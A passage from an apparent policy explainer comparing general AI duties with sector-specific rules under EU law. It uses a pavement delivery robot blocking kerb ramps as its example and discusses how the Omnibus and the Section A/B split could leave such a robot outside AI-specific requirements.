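A general AI standard would require the company to look for such hazards, test the network on wheelchair users and keep a log. But a company that never thought of kerb ramps could still pass. A rule for pavement robots could forbid them from waiting on kerb ramps, and a tester could check this in an afternoon. Specific rules like this are better, but regulators often write them only after an incident like Ackerman's.

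The two approaches work best together when general duties apply to every product until its sector has rules that protect people at least as well. The Omnibus does this for Section A products by allowing the Commission to limit the Act's duties where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify those cases by August 2, 2027.

The delivery robot doesn't benefit, because machinery is now in Section B. If its frozen network doesn't count as self-evolving, the robot may not need an outside assessment, and the AI requirements due in 2028 wouldn't apply to it. Its manufacturer would still have to meet the ordinary machinery rules, but could do so without meeting any rule written for AI or for pavements.
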